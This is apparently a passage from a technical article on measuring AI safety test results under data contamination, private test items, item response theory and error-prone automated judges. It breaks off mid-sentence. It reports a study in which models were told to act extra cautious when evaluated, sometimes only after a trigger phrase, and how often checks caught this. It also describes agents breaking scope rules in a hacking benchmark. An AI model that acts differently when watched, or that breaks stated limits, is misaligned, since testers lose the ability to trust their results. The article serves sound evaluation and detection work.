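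The plain average reports 10%, which is correct. The median category has 4 failures in 400, so the median reports 1%.

Jain and Orlitsky's deletion rule, set for 10% contamination, has a similar flaw. It deletes most of the categories in which the model is dangerous. The ten failing categories lie 90 points from the median, far over the threshold, and all the others score zero. The rule deletes seven of the ten before it stops, and reports an average of 3.9% for the remaining categories. Yet it would keep a session with all its failures hidden.

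The theorems account for this through η. Even if the tester treats the ten failing categories as contaminated, the failure rate in the other 90 is nine points below the overall rate. So η is at least nine points, and the guarantee allows an error of that size no matter how large the batches are.

A better estimator could not fix this, because the same results could also come from a model that fails 1% of requests in every category and a faulty judge that marked most answers in ten categories as harmful. The median of 1% would then be right. The two situations can produce identical verdicts on all 40,000 items, so no calculation on the verdicts can distinguish them.

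This problem is common in federated learning, where many devices or institutions jointly train a model without pooling their data. Researchers there use medians and similar rules to limit the damage from participants who send false updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) found that existing rules, including the median, can fail when honest participants have different data, even if nobody is cheating. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that medians and trimmed means rely heavily on honest participants having similar data. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that Huber-type rules give biased results when differences are large and there are many outliers. It proposes a penalty that stops growing beyond a cut-off, so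 that participants past the cut-off have no effect on the result. This is an improvement if those participants are attackers, but the same penalty applied to the 100 categories would completely ignore the failing ones.

Bucketing, the remedy in the 2020 paper, averages participants in small random groups before applying the robust rule. If the tester sorts the 100 categories into ten random groups of ten, a typical group contains one failing category and has a failure rate of 10%, so the median group rate is usually correct. But the median would also be 10% if a faulty judge had produced those ten high rates, so mixing the categories restores real failures to the estimate at the expense of protection against false ones.

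Medians are safest when every source measures the same quantity. Repeated sessions with the same pool of requests do this, and several judges grading one answer roughly do. *RoPoLL* (2026) combines such judges' grades with a form of median. A leaderboard that ranks models by their median score over different tasks mixes different quantities and has the same blind spot as the median category.

### When the outlier is the danger

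Robust estimators suit problems in which the typical value matters and the extremes are probably mistakes, but safety testers are often looking for the extremes. If a model gives ordinary answers to 1,999 requests and answers one more with usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the median score won't reveal the dangerous answer.

*DORO* (2021) deals with the same conflict in training. Some training methods concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, so that a model does not neglect minority groups. These methods are especially sensitive to bad data, because it also tends to have a high loss. *DORO* sets aside a chosen share of the highest-loss examples and concentrates on the worst of the remainder. This protects a minority group only if the group is larger than the share set aside. Similarly, if a tester discards the worst 5% of items in a safety test, this removes half of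 the failures when failures make up 10% of the items, and all of them when they make up 1%.

Safety testers can usually check an outlier by rereading the answer, an option Huber's theory doesn't assume. Even with ten suspicious categories of 400 answers each, they would need to read only a sample from each to see whether the judge had malfunctioned. Robust methods are therefore more useful for choosing which results to recheck than for estimating a score. Testers can recheck results with low Huber weights or high batch scores, correct those that are wrong, and keep the others at full weight. This removes only false failures, because false passes look like the majority and no outlier method will flag them.

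### Reporting by category

The simplest alternative to a robust average is to publish each category's failure rate next to the overall rate. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) does this for prediction errors, measuring a model's average error both overall and in the worst-off group, since either figure alone can hide a trade-off.

Suppose the running benchmark has 20 categories of 100 requests and all 20 failures are in one of them. The overall failure rate is 1%, but the rate in that category is 20%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 13% to 29%. Someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know that category's rate.

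Category rates also help when a leak is confined to one source. In the earlier example of eight equal sources, a jailbreak collection accounted for half the failures, and its leak cut the overall rate from 3% to 1.5%. The median source rate stays at 1.6% after the leak only because it never reflected the jailbreak failures. With separate rates, a tester who suspects the jailbreak collection can report 1.7% for the other seven sources and treat the eighth as unknown. The overall rate then lies between 1.5% and 14%, and writing new jailbreaks for that one category would eliminate nearly all of that range.

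Smaller groups have larger sampling errors, however. A category with no failures in 100 requests has a Wilson upper limit of 3.7%. The worst of many categories also looks bad partly by chance. If 20 categories of 100 requests each all have a true failure rate of 1%, there is an 81% chance that at least one shows three or more failures. Testing the worst category again on fresh requests would show how much of its rate was due to chance.

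Claims about every category also tolerate less contamination than claims about the whole benchmark. A 1% limit on the whole benchmark allows 20 contaminated items, and if they all fall in one category, a fifth of that category is contaminated. Suppose the observed failures are spread evenly, one to a category. The claim that the overall failure rate is below 5% then tolerates 4% chosen contamination, or 80 items. The claim that every category's failure rate is below 5% tolerates only 0.2%, because four hidden failures in a single category are enough to bring its rate to 5%.

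The result also depends on how the tester draws the categories. Suppose the 100 categories in the earlier example are combinations of ten topics and ten styles of request, and the model is vulnerable to one style, role-play, whatever the topic. If the tester groups the verdicts by topic, every topic has a failure rate of 10%, so the median is 10%. If the tester groups the same verdicts by style, role-play has a failure rate of 91% and the other nine styles have 1%, so the median is 1%. A report by topic alone would make the model look mildly unsafe everywhere, even though it fails on nearly every role-play request and rarely on anything else.

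## Narrowing the bounds with private items and answer patterns

Reporting by category shows where a model fails, but it doesn't narrow the worst-case range, because any category may contain contaminated items. The most direct way to narrow the range is to add private items, which the tester has kept unpublished and out of training data. A few dozen private items can give a tighter bound than thousands of public ones.

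### Fifty-nine private items

Suppose a model fails none of 10,000 public items, and the tester assumes chosen contamination of at most 5%. Without contamination, the model might have failed as many as 500 of those items, so the clean failure rate could be as high as 5%, or about 5.4% after allowing for sampling error.

Now suppose the model fails none of 59 private items. If its failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)⁵⁹, which is 4.8% when p is 5%. The tester can therefore rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. (The Wilson interval used earlier splits the risk of error between its two ends, so it would require 73 items.)

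In general, n private items without a failure match a clean-looking public test of any size once (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

| Chosen contamination of the public test (ε) | Best possible upper bound from public items | Private items needed for the same bound | 3/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 1% | 299 | 300 |
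| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

The rule holds only when the contamination is chosen rather than random. If it is random, 10,000 public items without a failure bound the failure rate below about 0.03% even at ε = 5%, and a private set would need about 9,500 items to give the same bound.

It also requires a perfect score. A model that fails 1% of clean requests has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 59. With one failure, the tester needs 93 private items to stay below 5%, and with two failures, 124. The tester must also fix the number of items in advance, because adding items until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

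### Combining private and public results

In the running benchmark, the model fails 20 of 2,000 public items, or 1%. If we add 300 private items of the same kind and it fails nine of them, or 3%, the gap of two percentage points estimates the bias in the public rate. Adding that gap to the public rate gives 3%, which is the private rate, so the public results no longer affect the estimate.

The public results can still narrow the range. The 95% Wilson interval for nine failures in 300 is 1.6% to 5.6%. If chosen contamination affects at most 2% of the public items, the public results put the clean rate at no more than 3.8%, so the combined range is 1.6% to 3.8%. Each interval can miss the clean rate 5% of the time, so the combined range contains it at least 90% of the time. If contamination may affect as much as 5% of the public items, the public limit rises to 7.1% and does not narrow the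 range.

Private items can also test an assumption about contamination. Random contamination of 2% would put the clean rate below 1.57%, just under the private set's lower limit of 1.59%, so these results are weak evidence against random contamination at that level. Under chosen contamination, the bias cannot exceed ε, so a two-point gap implies that ε is at least 2%. With 300 private items, though, the gap has a standard error of one point and a 95% interval from about zero to four points.

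The tester can make better use of the public set by writing each private item as a new version of a public one, then adding the average difference within pairs to the public rate. In the best case, where the two versions get different verdicts only when the public one hides a failure, this cuts the standard error from 0.99 to 0.84 points, about as much as adding 40% more private items would. But Golchin and Wetter found that refusals can depend heavily on wording, so real pairs would agree less often.

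The theorem by Chaudhuri and colleagues on ignoring heavily contaminated items shows when a tester can drop the public set altogether. When contamination strikes items at random with known probabilities, the smallest achievable squared error for results between 0 and 1 is, up to a constant factor, the minimum over t of

1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of items whose contamination probability is at most t. With m private items and a huge public set contaminated at rate ε, the choice is between 1/m and ε², so the private items are enough by themselves once m exceeds about 1/ε². That is 400 items at ε = 5%. The figure is much higher than 59 because the theorem has to cover failure rates near 50%, where sampling error is largest.

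### Learning from a small verified sample

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied the same combination for more complicated quantities. In their "semi-verified" model, a share 1 − ε of a large data set, possibly well under half, is genuine, and the rest can be anything. The analyst also has a few verified data points. Their method first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and then uses the verified points to choose among them. They expect that choosing among m candidates requires only on the order of log m verified points.

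The list can be short because bad data that resembles the good data can shift an average only slightly, while bad data that looks very different forms its own cluster and becomes a separate candidate.

The previous section's example of 100 categories shows how this could help. Only two explanations remained: either the model failed 91% of requests in ten categories, or the judge was faulty and the true failure rate there was 1%. Suppose the tester picks three answers from those ten categories at random and checks them by hand. The chance that all three are harmful is about 75% if the model is at fault and one in a million if the judge is.

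For a single failure rate, the theory offers nothing useful. Let σ be the standard deviation of one result and d the number of quantities to estimate. The guaranteed error is on the order of

σ √( log(2/(1 − ε)) / (1 − ε) )

while the average of k verified points has an error of about σ√(d/k). The untrusted data therefore helps when d is much larger than k. With one failure rate of 3%, σ is 17 percentage points, so the guarantee is far too loose. The 59 private items alone have a standard error of 2.2 points. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not shrink to zero even when nearly all the data is genuine. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) traces part of this looseness to the low accuracy of the lists that earlier algorithms produced, and proposes to improve on them.

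*Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies another variant, in which the analyst chooses which data points to verify. Safety testers can do this too, by rereading suspicious answers or writing new versions of items that may have leaked.

### When private items mislead

Comparing results on private and public items is misleading if one set is harder than the other, as happened in Young's comparison of guardrails. A tester can measure the difference in difficulty by giving both sets to a model that cannot have trained on either. Suppose an old model fails 10% of the public items and 20% of the private ones, while the model under test fails 1% and 3%. Subtracting the old model's ten-point gap from the new model's two-point gap gives −8, which is meaningless. It makes more sense to compare log-odds, the logarithm of the chance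 of failure divided by the chance of success. On that scale the private items are harder by 0.81, so a model that fails 3% of them should fail about 1.4% of the public ones. The new model failed 1%, so most of its gap is due to difficulty.

Clean reference models are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* checked 12 models against 11 benchmarks and found that for nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the items. It therefore compared models deliberately trained on leaked items with the clean model they started from. This correction was needed because paraphrasing the items of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points. With the correction, the method flagged six of eight models trained on original test items and neither of two controls, but it missed all eight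 models trained on the paraphrases. Comparing the paraphrases with newly generated items revealed that leak, with an average gap of 33 points. This suggests that private items should be new cases, not rewordings of old ones.

Reusing private items can let an unsafe model pass even if nobody has seen them. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model, each with a failure rate of 5%, and releases the first that passes all 59 private items. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. If the tester reveals only whether each version passed, lengthening the test to 104 items keeps the chance of a wrong pass in ten attempts to at most 5%.

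Private items can also leak. If one item in a set of 59 has leaked, the model could have passed it only because of the leak, and counting it as a failure raises the upper limit from 5% to 7.8%. Talwar (2026) warns in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* that hidden tests can leak through intrusion or repeated measurement, and that perhaps only large institutions can keep them fresh and secure. Running the test also risks a leak, since testing a closed model usually means sending the items to its developer's servers.

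Talwar also asks when a tester could do without fresh items. If the model may have trained on every test item and the tester sees only its answers to them, accurate evaluation is possible only when nearly all real requests come from a small set of distinct inputs. A transit agency's chatbot might qualify, because many users ask what a monthly pass costs and a memorised answer serves them as well as any other. Harmful requests seem less likely to qualify, because people trying to get past a refusal have reason to vary their wording.

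### How exam boards look for leaks

A tester without private items can still look for leaks in the pattern of answers across many models. Exam boards do this with people, using item response theory. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review its models, the simplest of which dates from Georg Rasch's work in 1960. Applied to a safety test, Rasch's model is

log-odds of a safe answer = θ − b

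where θ describes how safe the AI model is and b how difficult the item is. A common extension multiplies the right-hand side by a third number, the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. Both versions assume that once θ is known, a model's answers to different items are independent. A leak violates this assumption, because the leaked items become easier together, and only for the models that saw them.

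Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, add one term for leaks:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b + ξηδ

Here ξ is 1 for a test-taker with prior knowledge and 0 otherwise, η is 1 for a leaked item and 0 otherwise, and δ is the advantage from having seen the item. The extra term is nonzero only when a test-taker with prior knowledge meets a leaked item. The model assumes that anyone with prior knowledge has seen all the leaked items and that the advantage is constant. The fitting procedure jointly estimates who had prior knowledge and which items leaked, with neither known in advance.

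They tried it on a licensing exam with 170 items and 1,624 test-takers. The exam's administrators had separately investigated and flagged 41 people and 64 items. Using only right and wrong answers, the model gave a randomly chosen flagged person a higher suspicion score than an unflagged one 87% of the time, and did the same for items 84% of the time. Total scores and the share of correct answers per item did little better than guessing, at 55% and 52%. Adding response times raised the model's figures to 89% and 87%, because people answer questions faster when they have seen them before. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to response time might be the loss that Shihab and colleagues use to audit single models.

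Exam boards that reuse items also monitor them over time. In *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, Chen, Lee and Li (2020) note that the share of correct answers to an item can rise just because stronger candidates took the exam. They use item response theory to adjust for this and flag items whose share of correct answers has risen more than the candidates' ability explains. A tester who reuses private items on each generation of AI models would need the same adjustment, because newer models may fail an item less often even if they have never seen it before.

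*Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (Itaya and Hayashi, 2025) instead makes the fit itself robust by reducing the influence of test-takers whose answers are improbable under the model. One version weights each test-taker in proportion to the probability of their whole answer pattern raised to a power β. With β = 0.1, a pattern 1,000 times less probable than another gets half its weight, and with β = 0.5 it gets about 3%. A larger β gives more protection but makes the estimates less precise when the data is clean. The method protects the difficulty estimates from odd test-takers, but it doesn't correct those test-takers' own scores, which are usually what a safety tester wants to know.

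### Two explanations for one pattern

Answer patterns have a more basic ambiguity. The formula for log-odds with a leak can be rewritten as

θ − b + ξηδ = (θ + ξδ) − (b + (1 − η)δ) + (1 − ξ)(1 − η)δ

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, with the roles reversed. The suspects are honest and more able, the "leaked" items are clean, and everyone else had prior knowledge of the other items. Both versions predict exactly the same answers. On the licensing exam, the alternative is that 1,583 people had seen 106 items. Chen, Lu and Moustaki's fit can yield the ordinary explanation only because they also assume that prior knowledge is unrelated to ability.

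This assumption is usually reasonable for people but doubtful for language models, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed to old benchmarks. The table gives invented failure rates for two AI models on two sets of public items.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% |

A may have trained on set 1, which cut its failure rate there from 20% to 5%. Or A may be safer, set 2 may be harder, and B may have trained on set 2, which cut its failure rate there from 54% to 20%. In both cases, training lowers the log-odds of failure by the same amount.

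Private items can show whether A trained on set 1 or is safer. Out of 60 fresh items like those in set 1, A should fail about 12 if it trained on that set and about three if it is safer.

### From exam candidates to language models

In the largest application to safety so far, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted these models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. That is a small sample compared with exams, and the estimates were unstable without extra constraints. When they split the language models into two halves, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Constraints that discouraged extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

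Even 192 overstates the number of independent test-takers. Thirty-six of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and models from one developer probably share much of their training data, so a leak could reach dozens of models at once. If it reached most of the group, robust fitting would make the results worse, because the clean models would have the unusual answer patterns and be given less weight. If it reached every model, the fit would treat the leaked items as easy.

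The advantage from leaked items is also harder to detect when failures are rare. On the licensing exam, the estimated advantage was δ = 0.895, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.4. A candidate who would get 20 of 40 leaked items right gets about 28 instead. But if a model would fail only 1% of 40 leaked items, the same advantage cuts the expected number of failures from 0.4 to 0.16, a difference too small to detect. Items that every model passes carry no information about such differences, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them before fitting.

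Safety also doesn't fit on one scale. In the same study, a single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' benchmark abilities, and three factors explained 77%. The three roughly correspond to how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. If a tester fitted one scale to all eight benchmarks, a strict but honest model could look as if it had seen the HarmBench items.

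Other ordinary differences between models can look like leaks. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. On one task, two versions of a Mistral model had nearly equal scores, but one did about 30 points better when the correct option was A and the other about 35 points better when it was C. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also found that 21% of the MMLU items tested differed significantly in difficulty between English and Spanish, and 69% between English and Swahili.

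*BenchMarker* (2026) found, as expected, that contaminated items in multiple-choice tests were easier and had lower discrimination. However, it identified contaminated items by searching the web, and easy questions may be more likely to appear online in the first place.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more success at spotting individual models that behaved inconsistently. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then checked whether each model's answers on HarmBench were improbable for its estimated safety level. The check flagged 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, and 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% when the instruction applied to every item, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a safer one. Comparing a model with its own earlier results caught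 84% of these uniform cases, but this would help little with a new model that is supposed to be safer than the last.

The selective cases resemble a leak or a model recognizing some test items, so the high detection rates are encouraging. But the models were following a simple prompt, and a model trained to hide the change could be harder to catch. The threshold also flags 10% of normal models. If five of 192 models were affected, the check would flag four or five of them along with about 19 normal ones.

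Answer patterns are more convincing when some items are private. *GIM* (2026), a capability benchmark, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private items. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did visibly better on the public items. This is good evidence that no single model gained much from the public items, though the comparison might not reveal a gain that all the models shared.

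Item response theory can also reduce how many private items each test exposes. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each item based on the answers so far. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) cut the number of items roughly a hundredfold on benchmarks whose items vary widely in discrimination, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on several benchmarks from about ten items. Such a test would reuse the most informative items, so those would be the most likely to leak. Its results also depend heavily on the fitted item response model. On their own, ten clean items without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, and any tighter bound requires assuming that the new model's answers follow the same pattern as those of the models used in the fit.

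## Wrong verdicts from automated judges

Keeping items private protects a test against leaks, but it doesn't make an automated judge less likely to misgrade the answers. This kind of contamination is easier to deal with than a leak because people can reread some of the answers, measure how often the judge is wrong and correct the score.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Two numbers describe a judge. Its sensitivity, a, is the share of unsafe answers that it marks as unsafe. Its specificity, b, is the share of safe answers that it marks as safe. Let p be the failure rate that a perfect judge would find. The unsafe answers that the real judge catches add ap to the observed rate, and its false alarms add (1 − b)(1 − p):

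q = ap + (1 − b)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it, with a confidence interval, for any score that relies on a language model as judge. The judge has to be better than guessing, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). A small positive denominator makes the corrected rate unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

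On the running benchmark, q is 1%. Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsafe answers. The corrected rate then depends heavily on its specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms if nearly all 2,000 answers are safe | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.25% |
| 99.5% | about 10 | 0.63% |
| 99% | about 20 | 0% |
| 98% | about 40 | −1.28%, reported as 0% |

Sensitivity matters much less than specificity here. With 99.5% specificity, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% lowers the corrected rate from 0.63% to 0.53%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same imbalance for rare violations in online content. Nearly all answers are safe, and false alarms come from safe answers, so the effect of false alarms relative to the true rate p grows roughly as (1 − b)/p, where b is specificity.

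Even a good judge can be too inaccurate to measure rare failures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted pairs of reviewers' remarks into similar and not similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). With those error rates, any reported failure rate below 3.2% gives a negative corrected rate, which is set to zero. The judge would raise about 64 false alarms on the running benchmark even if the model never failed. If it reports only 20 failures, its specificity on this benchmark is probably higher than the calibration suggested. A negative corrected rate is therefore a reason to doubt the calibration, not evidence that the model is perfectly safe.

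To show with 95% confidence that the judge's specificity is at least 99.5%, a tester needs 598 safe answers with no false alarms. Rereading the 20 flagged answers takes less work. If people confirm that all 20 are harmful, no false alarms remain and the formula reduces to q/a. The tester can then read a random 300 of the 1,980 passed answers. If none is harmful, then at the same confidence level at most about 1% of the passed answers are harmful. That would add at most about 20 failures, for a total failure rate of at most about 2%.

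### A safety benchmark that used the correction

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 hacking tasks that they could complete only by breaking a stated rule about what they were allowed to do. If an agent submits the secret code hidden in the off-limits area, that proves a violation. For all other runs, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the record of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent broke the rule.

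To measure this judge's accuracy, an expert labelled 50 of those other runs that it had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, without seeing its verdicts. The expert agreed with 36 of the flags and found no violations in the cleared runs. After weighting for how often the judge flags a run, Caldwell and colleagues estimated its sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 90.5%.

For one model, Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged 9.3% of the runs without a submitted code. That is less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone, so the corrected rate for those runs is zero, and the model's estimated violation rate drops from 13.3% to 4.4%, the share of all runs in which it submitted the code. Caldwell and colleagues treat the uncorrected rates as their main result and the corrected ones as a sensitivity analysis. That seems right, because the correction depends on the judge's specificity,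 which varied a lot between samples. On another set of 100 runs, labelled by five people, it was only 65.4%. At that specificity, the corrected rate would be zero for six of the eight models, including one with 32.2% of its runs flagged.

The judge did not necessarily get worse between the two sets, since eight of its nine false alarms in the five-person set were on runs that one or two of the five people had also flagged. Specificity depends on how many borderline cases a test contains, so a tester can't safely assume that a judge's specificity on one test will hold on another.

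The sensitivity estimate of 100% is also uncertain, because finding no violations in 50 cleared runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 5.8% among such runs. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 51 violations in the 882 runs it cleared. About 238 of its 331 flags were probably right, so its sensitivity could be as low as 82%.

### A reported rate of zero

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check with human review for an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems and the check caught two. Across several batches combined, it caught about 18%. It also passed every conversation in a batch of 100 in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

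When q = 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is b − 1, which is never positive, so the corrected rate can't rise above zero, however many defects people find. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero from such a check gives no information about the true rate without independent human data.

The check reported no failures because nobody had connected it to the judge's quality scores. It marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check failed none of them, so its sensitivity to these defects was zero. If it also never raised a false alarm, the formula becomes 0/0, and any defect rate is consistent with the check's results.

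A zero from a judge with some known sensitivity is more useful. No failures in 100 conversations gives a 95% Wilson upper limit of 3.7%. If the judge caught at least 18% of defective conversations, the true rate would be at most 3.7%/0.18, or about 21%. (Zhang and colleagues' 18% can't support that calculation, because it counts recurring problems and not conversations. They give the same warning about their own illustration, in which a reported 10% becomes 29% to 56%.)

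A perfect score on a refusal test has the same weakness. Evaluators can check such a score by mixing known harmful answers into the ones the judge reads. If they plant 14 and the judge flags them all, its sensitivity to answers of that kind is at least 80% with 95% confidence. The planted answers must be as hard to recognise as the tested model's own failures, which is difficult to arrange when the model has few known failures to copy.

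### When only limits on the judge's accuracy are known

A tester who doesn't trust an exact sensitivity or specificity may still be willing to assume a minimum for each. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* derives the bounds that follow. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, then

(q + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ q/a

The upper bound holds because the judge flags at least a share a of the failures, so q is at least ap. The lower bound holds because the judge can flag at most all the failures plus a share 1 − b of the safe answers. Both bounds are tight for pass–fail verdicts.

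If the judge on the running benchmark has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 99%, the failure rate is between 0% and 1.25%. Replacing q with its upper Wilson limit of 1.54% raises the upper bound to 1.93%. Only sensitivity affects the upper bound, so the failure rate is below t as long as the judge catches more than a fraction q/t of the failures. Ignoring sampling error, the rate is below 2% if the judge catches more than half of them.

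This range is much narrower than the worst-case range for chosen contamination, even though every miss is a real failure counted as a pass. Sensitivity limits misses as a share of failures, not of all items. A judge that catches 20 of 25 failures misses five, which is 0.25% of the benchmark.

The paper's example uses 1,000 responses, of which experts considered 65.0% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all responses, catching 79.5% of the toxic ones and passing 87.1% of the others. Putting these two rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula necessarily gives 65.0%, because they were measured on the same responses. Treating the rates as minimums gives a range of 49.7% to 70.7% for the toxic share. Allowing for sampling error in the rates widens the range to 46.8% to 74.4%.

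Adding the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did not narrow the range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three and its verdicts alone determined both ends. Keeping only the number of votes per response, and not which model cast them, widened the range from 21 points to 38. Without a minimum accuracy for the judges, no number of them would help, because their verdicts might be unrelated to the truth and any rate from 0% to 100% would fit.

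### The geometric median of a panel

Testers also try to reduce judging errors by averaging the grades of several judges. *RoPoLL* applies Huber's model to such a panel, with judges taking the place of items. Each of N judges grades an answer on d scales, such as helpfulness and honesty. With probability 1 − αᵢ, judge i's grades scatter around the true grades y. With probability αᵢ, they come from an arbitrary distribution with mean mᵢ. The average of the panel then has a bias of

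( α₁(m₁ − y) + … + α_N(m_N − y) ) / N

*RoPoLL* replaces the average with the geometric median, the point z whose total distance from the judges' grades y₁ to y_N is smallest:

‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − y_N‖

No general formula gives this point for two or more scales, so a computer approximates it in steps. It starts at the average of the judges' grades and gives each judge a weight of 1 divided by the distance from the current estimate to that judge's grades. The weighted average becomes the new estimate, and the computer repeats the calculation until the estimate stops changing. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero.

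Suppose two judges grade an answer (8, 7) and (7, 8) on two scales from 0 to 10. A third judge's output is unreadable, and the program records it as (0, 0). The average is (5, 5). The first two judges are each 3.61 away from it and the third is 7.07 away, so their weights, the inverses of these distances, are 0.277, 0.277 and 0.141. The weighted average is (5.98, 5.98). Repeating the reweighting gives 6.61, 6.96 and 7.12 on both scales, and the estimate settles at 7.21. The first two judges average 7.5 on each scale, so the failed judge lowers each grade by 0.29, compared with 2.5 under the plain average.

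With N judges, the breakdown point is N/2 rounded up, divided by N. It is 2/3 for three judges and 3/5 for five, and it approaches one half for large panels. When judges grade on a single scale, the geometric median is the ordinary median, and for pass–fail verdicts from an odd number of judges it is the majority vote. The method therefore offers safety testers something new only when judges grade answers on several scales.

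### What the experiments found

The experiments used 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, mostly in panels of three. They used three datasets of graded answers, none of which is a safety test. HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 answers that people graded on five scales, and UltraFeedback has 1,000 answers that GPT-4 graded on four. The third dataset, a slice of HelpSteer 3, has 100 comparisons on a single preference scale. The researchers replaced up to half of the judges' grades with false ones and compared each panel's result with the reference grades.

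| Grades replaced with | Error of the geometric median compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Up to 6.4% larger, typically 0.9% |
| The true grade plus plain noise | Slightly larger |
| Zeros, or the scale turned upside down | Little different |
| The top or bottom of each scale at random | About 19% smaller for one panel with 30% replaced |
| Values far outside the scale | 10 to 1,000 times smaller |

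The gains therefore appear only under some kinds of biased corruption. In the fourth row, the panel had 38 billion parameters in total and an error of 1.18, while a single judge with 675 billion had an error of 1.55. But 30% of the single judge's grades were also false, so this doesn't show that the small panel is better in normal use.

The researchers also measured a naturally occurring fault, in which the program can't parse a judge's output and records zeros. It affected an average of 0.59% of grades on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3. (The paper attributes a rate of 33% to the smallest judge, but its own chart shows no judge above 16%, and the charted rates already account for the 3.38% average.) The geometric median made little difference for some kinds of corruption, including zeros. These zeros are easy to spot, however, so a tester can leave the unreadable grades out. On a scale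 where zero means harmless, recording an unreadable grade as zero would turn a technical fault into a safe verdict.

### Fixed scales and small panels

On a scale from 0 to K, contamination can bias the average by at most K times the average contamination rate, provided that the program rejects grades outside the scale. For HelpSteer 2, with grades from 0 to 4 and 0.59% of them corrupted, the limit is 0.024 points. *RoPoLL* argues that even a little contamination can bias the average without limit, though it also notes that its scores are bounded. A few scores in its data do fall outside the scale, down to −1.

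The largest gains in the table depend on the missing range check. At 40% corruption on HelpSteer 2, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median had an error of about 9.2. Any set of grades within the 0–4 scale would have had a smaller error than either.

A panel of three also tolerates only one bad judge per answer. If each judge fails independently on 3.38% of answers, two or more fail on the same answer 0.3% of the time. This rises to 2.8% if each judge fails on 10% of answers, and to 21.6% at 30%, the level in the paper's main comparison.

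The theory guarantees little for such a small panel. The main theorem bounds the error with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where N is the number of judges and β is a margin below one half. For three judges, that guaranteed minimum is no higher than 31%. The proven bound on the error also does not shrink as judges are added. The *RoPoLL* abstract for the ICML 2026 conference still says that the error falls in proportion to 1/√N, but the full paper calls that claim incorrect.

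### Judges that make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that judges fail independently. *RoPoLL* gives a typical correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 between judges' grades, but accurate judges would give similar grades even if their errors were independent, because their grades follow the quality of the answer. The paper also reports a more relevant correlation, 0.45 to 0.53, for whether judges come close to the reference grades on the same answers.

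If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel carries about as much information as

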